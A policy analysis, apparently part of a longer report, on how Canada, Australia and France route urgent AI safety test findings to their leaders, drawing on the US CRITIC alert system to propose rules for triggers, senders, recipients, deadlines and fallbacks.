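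That description dates from when Nathalie Drouin was both adviser and deputy clerk, the second most senior official in PCO. Drouin left in March 2026 to become ambassador to France. Carney announced that David Morrison would become senior diplomatic and international affairs adviser and that Dominic Rochon, the government's chief information officer, would become deputy secretary for national security and intelligence. Bronskill (2026) reported in *Questions linger about duties of incoming national security and intelligence adviser* that the adviser's post briefly seemed to have disappeared. PCO then said that Morrison would take on that job too, but did not say whether he would also serve as secretary to the council.

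Some of the uncertainty has since cleared. In October, Morrison told MPs about the coming national security strategy, as Bronskill (2026) reported in *National security strategy to address array of threats coming soon*, which suggests that Morrison has a leading part in preparing it. But the branch that deals with security now has two heads. Privy Council Office's *National Security, Intelligence and International Affairs* lists Morrison and Rochon side by side and does not specify which of them should receive warnings. An ISED official might reasonably prefer to take an alarming cyber result to Rochon, who used to run the government's technology. Morrison is the adviser but also represents Carney in preparing for the G7 and G20 summits, and could be abroad when a warning arrives.

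A prime minister can also give the adviser personal instructions. Drouin received hers in a published letter, the Government of Canada's *Mandate Letter of the National Security and Intelligence Advisor*, which covers identifying and responding to threats. The letter was addressed to Drouin by name, so it is unclear how far it binds a successor with a different combination of jobs.

| Step | Public basis for the link | Written duty to pass on an urgent finding |
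|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-funded researcher to the institute | Contribution agreement between ISED and CIFAR | None found |
| NRC team to the institute | Memorandum of understanding | None found |
| Institute to Solomon | The institute's place in Solomon's department | None found |
| Institute to CSE and the Cyber Centre | General promises in the AI strategy | None found |
| CSE or ISED to the adviser | The adviser's role in coordinating security agencies | None found for AI test results |
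| Adviser to Carney | Written description of the adviser's role | Yes, but only a general duty to brief |

So the only step with a written duty is the one furthest from the testers. It helps if Morrison hears of a finding, but nothing published ensures this.

The government may soon fill the gap. The Privy Council Office's *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026), the first national security strategy in more than twenty years, lists frontier AI among the challenges the country must withstand, along with climate change and pandemics. According to *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die* (da Mota, 2026), five more detailed policies will follow, including one on intelligence. That policy would be a natural place to instruct the institute to report certain results to CSE and the adviser.

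### The December breach

The security agencies' part of this chain was publicly tested on 1 December 2026, when the government confirmed that attackers had stolen data from its networks and Carney called advances in AI a growing threat to national security (Scripps News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026)). The breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in the foreign ministry's export control system. The attackers seemed to have used AI-assisted tools.

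By the following day, McGuinty said that the attack was under control and that CSE was installing patches, according to The Canadian Press's *'We are not doomed'* (2026). CSE's chief, Scott Jones, told a conference that there was no reason to panic. The Cyber Centre then reported that it had found no other incident in which attackers had compromised information.

Carney evidently knew about the breach by the day of the announcement, but the date he first heard is not public, and the government had been detecting unauthorised activity for several weeks. The case also began with an attack on a federal system, the kind of work CSE knows best, with victims to notify and software to repair. A test result from the NRC would involve none of these, so someone in ISED would first have to persuade CSE that a model that had harmed nobody deserved the same attention.

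### Australia's industry department

The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025 and placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The national AI plan, published a week later, gave it A$29.9 million. The institute's tasks are to monitor and test advanced AI, share what it learns, and help ministers and regulators respond.

The department was working on AI safety before it had an institute. By July 2025 Australia and Canada were jointly leading the international network's research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. The two countries also have a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Their industry departments signed it rather than their institutes, which is a small sign of where authority lies in both countries.

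Controlling who sees a result before publication is simpler in Australia than in Canada, because the Australian institute's core staff work for the department and their managers can decide. Canadian officials have less control over an academic with a CIFAR grant. The Australian institute will have the same difficulty if it commissions tests from universities.

In Australia, as in Canada, an urgent cyber finding has to go from the industry department to another part of government. The Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the national cyber security centre, belongs to the defence portfolio. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who organises the response to major incidents, works in the Department of Home Affairs. The Office of National Intelligence, which assesses intelligence for the government, reports directly to the prime minister, but an industry official would probably not think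 to call it first.

The institute has also promised to help regulators, so its findings could go to them too. A finding about a model that gives dangerous medical advice could go first to the medicines regulator, and one about fraud to the financial regulator. This makes sense for ordinary findings, which a regulator can handle without involving the prime minister. But if a model could attack both hospitals and banks, each regulator might assume that another had reported the danger.

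No published rule found so far specifies when the institute must contact any of these bodies. The evidence comes mainly from the institute's founding documents, so an agreement made during its first year of work could have changed this.

### France's joint leadership

France announced INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, at the end of January 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. The government brought together four existing bodies without creating a new legal one. They are the cyber agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data experts that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

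The Directorate General for Enterprise, part of the economy ministry, steers France's institute jointly with the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN). The SGDSN serves the prime minister and is also secretariat to the defence and security council, which the president chairs. It can therefore bring a finding to both the prime minister, who heads the government, and the president, who takes the most serious decisions on defence.

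By contrast, a warning from Canada's industry department has to go through another organisation to reach the prime minister's security staff. The French institute is also formally closer to the prime minister than Australia's, and its position resembles what Britain attempted by moving AISI to the Cabinet Office. The SGDSN is a permanent secretariat, and it carried on with its work when France changed prime minister in December 2024 and again in September 2025.

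The benefit is greatest when ANSSI makes the finding, since it is attached to the SGDSN. Its experts could warn the secretariat through their own chain of command, and the agency is used to handling cyber incidents around the clock. It also works with the intelligence services and the armed forces in France's coordination centre for cyber crises.

An Inria researcher is much further from the prime minister. Inria is a public research institute with its own leadership and ministries, and its staff normally publish their work. LNE is a testing laboratory with links to industry. If either found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it would have to decide whether to call the secretariat, the enterprise directorate or its own ministry. INESIA therefore shares some of the Canadian institute's problem, although one of its two leaders is much closer to the prime minister.

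Joint leadership could help if the two sides check each other. The enterprise directorate supports French technology companies, so it might hesitate over a result that embarrassed one of them, while the SGDSN would have less reason to wait. Joint leadership could also delay a warning if each side expected the other to send it or insisted on agreeing the wording first. It is unclear from the public descriptions of INESIA which of them leads in an emergency.

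The placement has therefore shortened the path to the prime minister, but there is no published procedure for reporting along it. The SGDSN could inform the prime minister the same evening. However, no public text obliges the four members to inform the SGDSN, and its general duties do not specify any AI test result that it must pass on.

### Three countries under the five-part test

| Part | Canada | Australia | France |
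|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None published | None published | None published |
| Sender | No named post; the institute's office in ISED is the likeliest | No named post | No named post; two bodies steer and four carry out the work |
| Recipient | None for urgent findings; Solomon answers for the institute | None for urgent findings; the industry minister is the likely first contact | None for urgent findings; the SGDSN is the likely first contact |
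| Deadline | None published | None published | None published |
| Fallback | None published | None published | None published; joint leadership offers a second contact in practice |

As of early December 2026, Canada, Australia and France appeared to have no published route for urgent findings, though each may have an internal or classified one. An unpublished route seems most likely in France, because the SGDSN routinely handles secret procedures and would have little reason to publish this one. In Canada and Australia, an industry department would have to write at least the first part of the route, and its instructions to its own testers need not be secret.

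## How to write a route for urgent findings

A complete route for urgent findings could fit on one page, but it is hard to write because most of the choices reduce one risk but increase another. A rule that makes officials send more warnings also makes them send more false ones, and a rule that lets a tester bypass a minister weakens the minister, whom voters can hold responsible. One precedent is the fast channel that the United States has run since 1958 to send the president news of attacks and international crises.

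### The CRITIC system

CRITIC, short for critical information, is a label that American intelligence officers put on their most urgent messages. President Eisenhower approved the system after several late warnings. According to NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, he learned of the Sputnik launch in October 1957 a day after it happened, and an alert during the Suez crisis a year earlier took seven hours to leave the agency's building. The goal was to get critical information to the president within ten minutes. The ten minutes start when somebody recognises that the information meets the criteria, so time spent assessing it beforehand does not count.

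Delivery times fell quickly but did not meet the goal at first. According to Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified CIA account, comparable messages had taken an average of nine and a half hours to get from an officer in the field to a reader in Washington. The average dropped to about an hour and a half in the first months and to an hour or less by the end of the first year. Better equipment helped, and so did a rule that the label alone was enough to send a message to all the main agencies at once. Some officers did not understand this rule and added recipients. One addressed a message to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose staff had to wake him in the night, and nobody else could see it until he released it.

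The latest public rules are in the Intelligence Community directive *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, dated early February 2015 (Aftergood, 2015, *DNI Issues Directive on “Critical Information”*). Any government official in the intelligence community may start a CRITIC message. Officials who doubt whether a report is serious enough, or cannot confirm it, should send it anyway.

This system is poorly suited to a disputed test result. The directive defines critical information broadly, as anything about possible threats that needs the president's immediate attention, but nearly all its examples are events, such as an attack on American forces or the kidnapping of an official. It also refers to the decisions, intentions and actions of foreign governments, organisations and individuals. An unreleased model in San Francisco is not obviously any of these, and it has not yet harmed anyone. The American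 centre is also outside the intelligence community, so its testers would need an intelligence officer to start the message for them, while the NSA's own testers could start one directly.

A test result is also harder to confirm than an attack. Several people usually see an attack, and their reports confirm or correct one another within hours. Only one team may have seen a test result, and the company can reply that the testers had switched off the safeguards or made the task too easy. A president who hears of a missile strike knows roughly what sort of decision to expect, but would first need an explanation of what it means for a model to complete a simulated attack. A fast channel can still carry such a result, provided the message states the test conditions, the number of successful runs and who disagrees.

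### Trigger: a fixed threshold or expert judgement

A fixed threshold saves officials from arguing when they need to act. RAND Europe, Britain's AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyber-attacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that without agreed triggers, participants spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding.

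Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action. Officials also cannot set a threshold for a danger that nobody has thought of. Experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, said that small gains in capability can build up without any single jump large enough to set off an alarm.

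Expert judgement can catch both unforeseen dangers and those that build up slowly, but a superior can dispute a judgement more easily than a test score. The obvious solution is to send an alert automatically whenever a test is passed or two senior testers state in writing that a result may need a decision within days.

Another approach is to base alerts on written claims. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have companies write a "national security case" for each frontier model before release, and report any event that weakened a claim in it. An institute could do the same with its own assessments. If it had told ministers that a model could not attack industrial equipment without expert help, any result that cast doubt on that claim would trigger an alert. Officials might still disagree about how much doubt is enough, but they would be discussing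 a specific claim.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which imagines a government-run project to build AI as capable as people, recommends setting the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for stopping work. The gap gives leaders time to prepare. It also makes disputes less damaging, because reporting has few downsides. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises, and mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and treat the ranking as tentative. If it holds up in a fuller study, officials could safely gather the right people while still arguing about whether to restrict the model.

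However, a low threshold produces more false alarms than one might expect, even with good testers. Suppose an institute tests 40 models a year and 2 of them are urgent. The testers catch 90% of the urgent ones and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. They would send 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alerts a year and 0.1 × 38 = 3.8 false ones. The head of government would receive an alert about every nine weeks, and about two out of three would be false.

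If the testers followed the CRITIC rule and sent every doubtful case, they might catch 99% of the urgent models but flag 30% of the others. That would give 1.98 true alerts and 11.4 false ones a year. They would catch one more urgent model every five or six years but raise more than seven extra false alarms every year. A prime minister's staff could soon stop reading the alerts.

A second team could repeat each flagged test. In the original example, if the second team had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 1.62 true alerts and only 0.38 false ones would remain each year. But the institute would miss 0.38 urgent models a year instead of 0.2, and every alert would arrive later. It is therefore better to send the first alert marked as unconfirmed, then repeat the test and send a correction if the second result does not confirm the first.

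### Sender: one authorised person or several

With a single authorised sender, ministers receive one consistent account, and everyone else knows whom to tell. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* makes this case for a single American coordinator, who would receive reports from companies, researchers and whistleblowers and pass the serious ones to the right agencies. It estimates that an office of 15 people with about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The drawback of a single sender is that urgent findings may not reach ministers if that person is absent or timid.

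CRITIC avoids this by separating the writing of a message from its transmission. Hastings-Woodhouse, drawing on a 1979 description, explains that any government official could write a message but only the NSA could transmit it. The same split would suit an AI institute, where any tester on duty could write an alert and a government operations room, which has staff at all hours, could deliver it. The operations room would not need to understand the model, and it should have no power to judge the alert, because that would in effect make it the single authorised sender.

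Analysts at the centre can add context to an urgent alert in a separate note while the alert is already on its way. There is a good argument for some central judgement, because a tester might not know that an intelligence service has caught criminals trying to steal the same model. Tidwell explains that headquarters in Washington kept the right to evaluate messages from officers in the field before passing them to the White House, because the officers did not have all the relevant information.

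*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new American unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. It also recommends at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Without one, a worried tester calling at night might reach an ordinary cyber hotline, where staff could mistake the warning for a report of a software fault.

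### Recipient: the minister first, or the minister and security adviser together

The case for telling the minister first is constitutional. The minister answers for the institute in the legislature and should not learn of its findings from a rival's office. A security adviser is usually unelected and may prefer to keep everything secret. But a minister who has just praised the model in question has a reason to hold back an alert, and nobody else would know about it. If the minister and the security adviser receive the alert at the same time, the minister can no longer hold it back but loses nothing else.

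When an urgent finding goes to two recipients, each may assume that the other has told the head of government. The rule should therefore make one of them responsible for doing so. In most countries the security adviser is the better choice, since briefing the leader is already part of the job.

A second reporting route makes an urgent finding more likely to arrive. Suppose the finding passes through four people, each of whom passes it on with a probability of 0.9. It arrives with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A separate route with only two steps delivers it 81% of the time. Both routes fail in 0.34 × 0.19, or about 6.5%, of cases, so at least one succeeds about 93% of the time.

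This calculation assumes that the two routes fail independently. If the same duty officer has to start both, they can't deliver more than 90% of findings, and with these figures they deliver about 88%. If the officer refuses to send a finding, neither route delivers it.

Both routes can also fail when different people share a motive. Suppose a finding would embarrass the government a week before an election, and the minister and the security adviser both owe their posts to the prime minister. They might normally act independently, but in this case both could decide to wait. The second route should therefore go through someone with different interests, such as a career official in the cyber agency.

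*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes leaving most reports to working groups of agencies and sending only very severe and pressing risks, such as a threat of hundreds of deaths or more, to the president and the National Security Council. This protects the president's attention, but somebody has to guess from a laboratory test how many people might die, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

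### Deadline: a number of hours or "promptly"

Testers have reason to prefer "promptly" to a fixed time limit, because it lets them repeat a strange result before they alarm anyone. A fixed limit might push them to send raw numbers or to put off writing the result down. But existing rules for cyber incidents show that organisations can work to fixed limits. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, American federal agencies have one hour to report an incident to the main civilian cyber agency, and a 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would give AI companies 24 hours.

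The right time limit for reporting depends on how soon the recipient might need to act. If testers find a serious problem on Friday evening and the company plans to release the model on Tuesday, a 72-hour limit expires on Monday evening and leaves the government one night to respond. Setting two deadlines would address the worry that a short limit would rush the testers. The institute could have two hours to send a short, unconfirmed alert and two days to send a proper assessment.

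The time at which the clock starts matters just as much. CRITIC's ten minutes start when someone recognises the event. That works for an explosion, but a tester who is unsure about a result has not yet recognised anything, and so has unlimited time. A better starting point is a time that a computer records, such as when the log shows the model completed the task. If nobody reads the log until Monday, the institute will have missed the deadline before anyone knew of the result. This gives managers a reason to have somebody read the logs at weekends, though it may seem harsh.

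### Fallback: an empty post or a superior who refuses

Vacancies are fairly easy to plan for. The rule should name posts instead of people, list deputies in order and set a time after which an official who hasn't replied is treated as absent. Nobody should fill two places on the list, but Raman does in the American chain while the centre lacks a permanent director.

It is harder to write a rule for a minister who refuses to pass on an alert, because the minister may have a good reason to wait, such as a private promise from the company to postpone the release. If officials could bypass a minister whenever they disagreed, they might also do it in ordinary arguments about policy. But the bypass leads only to the head of government, who is the minister's superior. A reasonable compromise is to let the minister attach comments to an alert but not stop it, and to limit this rule to results that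 have met the trigger.

The bypass should be a duty, not just a permission like the one in H.R. 9363. If the bypass is only permitted, an official who uses it has chosen to defy a superior and may be punished for it later. If it is required, the official can truthfully say that there was no choice.

Some disputes are about whether a test was sound, and these need a different procedure. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel like that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. Employees can stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, which matters because agencies have occasionally punished people who used such channels, despite rules against it. A panel is too slow for urgent findings, but it could settle whether the institute has been using the wrong threshold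 for six months.

Publication works better as a deterrent than as a last resort. Officials who expect the full result to come out in three months have less reason to suppress it now. As a last resort, publishing stops ministers from hiding a result, but it also informs attackers, and the people who blocked the alert may control clearance for publication too. A government can also stop publication quickly, as the White House did when it halted the American centre's published evaluations.

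Reporting to the legislature is similarly useful, but an annual report comes too late for an emergency, and a full technical account could leak. A short confidential notice would avoid both problems. Within a day of sending an alert, the institute could tell the chair of a committee with security clearance when it sent the alert and whether the leader's office had acknowledged it. A chair from the governing party might keep quiet, so a senior opposition member should also receive the notice. Neither can order a company to delay a release, but both can question the prime minister about the alert the next morning.

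### Closeness and independence

Governments differ in how close to the leader they place their testers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Chatham House, recommends that AI safety institutes have a formal role in responding to crises and place staff near the centres of political power. It argues that the responses to the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyber-attack worked partly because experts already had recognised authority.

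They also found that disputes over politicised expertise had weakened the response to the COVID-19 pandemic, which is a reason for caution. Experts who work closely with a president are easier to dismiss as loyal to that president, and they may also learn which news the president wants to hear. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* accordingly asks for a coordinator whose funding and staffing keep it free of excessive influence from any party.

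The Federation of American Scientists applied this concern to the NSA in October. Under Trump's June order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for dangerous models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation's paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. The centres' contracts restrict other work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

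This would make the American trigger more trustworthy, although several of these centres already work for the Defense Department and may be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. It would do less to speed up a warning, because outside assessment takes time. The Federation's paper treats that delay as manageable.

Closeness to ministers and independence conflict less than people often suggest, because they depend on different rules. An institute's place in government mostly affects how quickly an alert arrives. The director's security of tenure, the budget and control over the wording affect whether the alert is still accurate when it arrives. A government could put its testers in the prime minister's department, give their director a fixed term and forbid anyone to edit an alert.

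If a government can adopt only one of these protections, the sender's control over the wording is probably the most valuable. An office close to the leader helps when the leader wants the news, as Burnham did when AISI's directors wrote to him in November, but it also gives staff more opportunities to discourage the sender when the leader would rather not hear it. No rule can make a leader act on a warning, but a leader can't easily deny having received an unedited message with a recorded delivery time.

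### What companies can hold back

In the RAND Europe exercises, governments had to rely on what the developer of FlowGPT chose to share. Officials had a political reason not to press too hard, because the state had publicly backed and funded the company. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public money and government contracts as leverage to obtain more information. That might work with a national champion, but it would probably work much less well with a foreign company that has plenty of other customers.

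Companies are understandably cautious about reporting, for reasons including trade secrets, legal liability and their reputation. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* therefore recommends legal protection for those who report, modelled partly on a 2015 American law on sharing information about cyber threats. A ban on passing a company's secrets to competitors encourages honesty. But lawmakers need to word the protection carefully, because a ban on using a report to regulate the company, as in H.R. 9363, could leave ministers with a warning they are not allowed to act on.

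Redaction causes the most trouble when it comes before the first alert. An access agreement could let the institute send urgent findings to named officials without prior clearance, provided that the company receives a copy at the same time and may attach a reply. The company would keep its right to ask for redactions in the published version. While access is voluntary, some companies might refuse to lend models on these terms, but a first alert needs very little confidential material. Officials need to know the model's name, what it did, under what conditions, and when the company plans to release it, but not how it was trained.

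Wasil and colleagues propose placing government auditors inside companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, to reduce dependence on the companies' own accounts. They also propose regular interviews with the companies' researchers, who are often the first to notice a new capability. An auditor who has seen the original result knows what a redacted report leaves out, but would still need a written right to telephone somebody about it.

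### Proposals from outside government

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, has argued for several years that the state learns too little about AI failures. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, wrote that the government should learn of new harms through a proven reporting process, not from the news. In September 2025 the Centre made 34 proposals. As Gevao summarises them in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, companies would have to report serious incidents, and ministers could demand information from them, direct their actions and restrict access to a model during a crisis.

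A fast alert is worth much less if the person who receives it cannot act on it. Shaffer Shane told TIME that without new powers ministers might reach for levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, makes the same point about the United States, where it finds no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Most of these proposals improve either what the state learns from companies or what ministers can do afterwards, and leave the steps in between to custom.

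| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists: outside assessors for the NSA's tests | An unchecked trigger | Who must tell the president, and how soon |
| Wasil and colleagues: an emergency unit, an expert hotline and auditors inside companies | The lack of a sender on duty, and late information from companies | A deadline, and what happens if the unit's head refuses |
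| Centre for Long-Term Resilience: compulsory incident reports and emergency powers | Companies' silence, and ministers' lack of powers | The path from AISI to the prime minister |
| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*: one government coordinator | Uncertainty about whom to tell | A time limit for the last step to the president |
| *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*: reports within 24 hours | A vague trigger and a missing deadline for companies | The steps after the agency receives the report |
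| Hastings-Woodhouse: a version of CRITIC for AI | The sender, the recipient and part of the fallback | How to adapt it to private companies' models |

### A model route

A government could combine these ideas in five rules. The hours are suggestions, and each country would fill in its own posts.

1. **Trigger.** The tester on duty sends an alert when a model completes any task on a confidential list, or when two senior testers state in writing that a result may need a government decision within days.
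2. **Sender.** The tester writes the alert on a one-page form, and the government's operations room transmits it. Neither needs permission from a superior or from the company.
3. **Recipient.** The operations room sends the alert to the responsible minister, the national security adviser and the head of the cyber or health agency at the same moment. The adviser must brief the head of government.
4. **Deadline.** The alert leaves within two hours of the time in the test log. The adviser briefs the head of government within four hours of receiving it, and the institute sends a fuller assessment within two days.
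5. **Fallback.** If the adviser has not acknowledged the alert within 30 minutes, the operations room calls the deputy. If the leader's office has not confirmed the briefing on time, the agency head must call that office directly. Superiors and the company may add comments but may not delay or edit the alert.

Suppose an engineer discovers on a Friday evening that a model could take control of a water-treatment plant. Under these rules, the engineer would know whether a phone call counts as a written result, and the prime minister would hear of the finding by early Saturday morning, three days before the company's planned release.

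### Rehearsing it

The State Department (2005) offers a simple model for rehearsal. Its manual required every embassy to practise sending a CRITIC message once a year. The duty officer wrote a text and communications staff put it into a ready-made template, within a ten-minute limit for the exercise.

An AI institute could run similar drills every three months, without warning and sometimes at a weekend. The organisers would put an invented result in the test log and wait for somebody to notice it. In some drills they would ask one official to be unreachable and another to refuse to pass the alert on, so that staff have to use the fallback. In others they would put a mistake in the result to see how quickly the correction follows the alert. Every message should carry the word "exercise", as the embassies' messages did.

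Ministers also need to practise deciding what to do about an alert, which is harder than receiving one. A session like RAND Europe's, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing the cabinet, would show whether they understand the form and know which powers they have. A company that gives the institute access to its models should take part in at least one session a year, because its lawyers may interpret the access agreement differently from the testers.

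One successful drill proves little about whether the route works. The four-step chain that delivers 66% of findings would still pass five drills in a row about one time in eight. The organisers should therefore record the time of every step over several years and give the figures to the legislature's committee, including those from failed drills.
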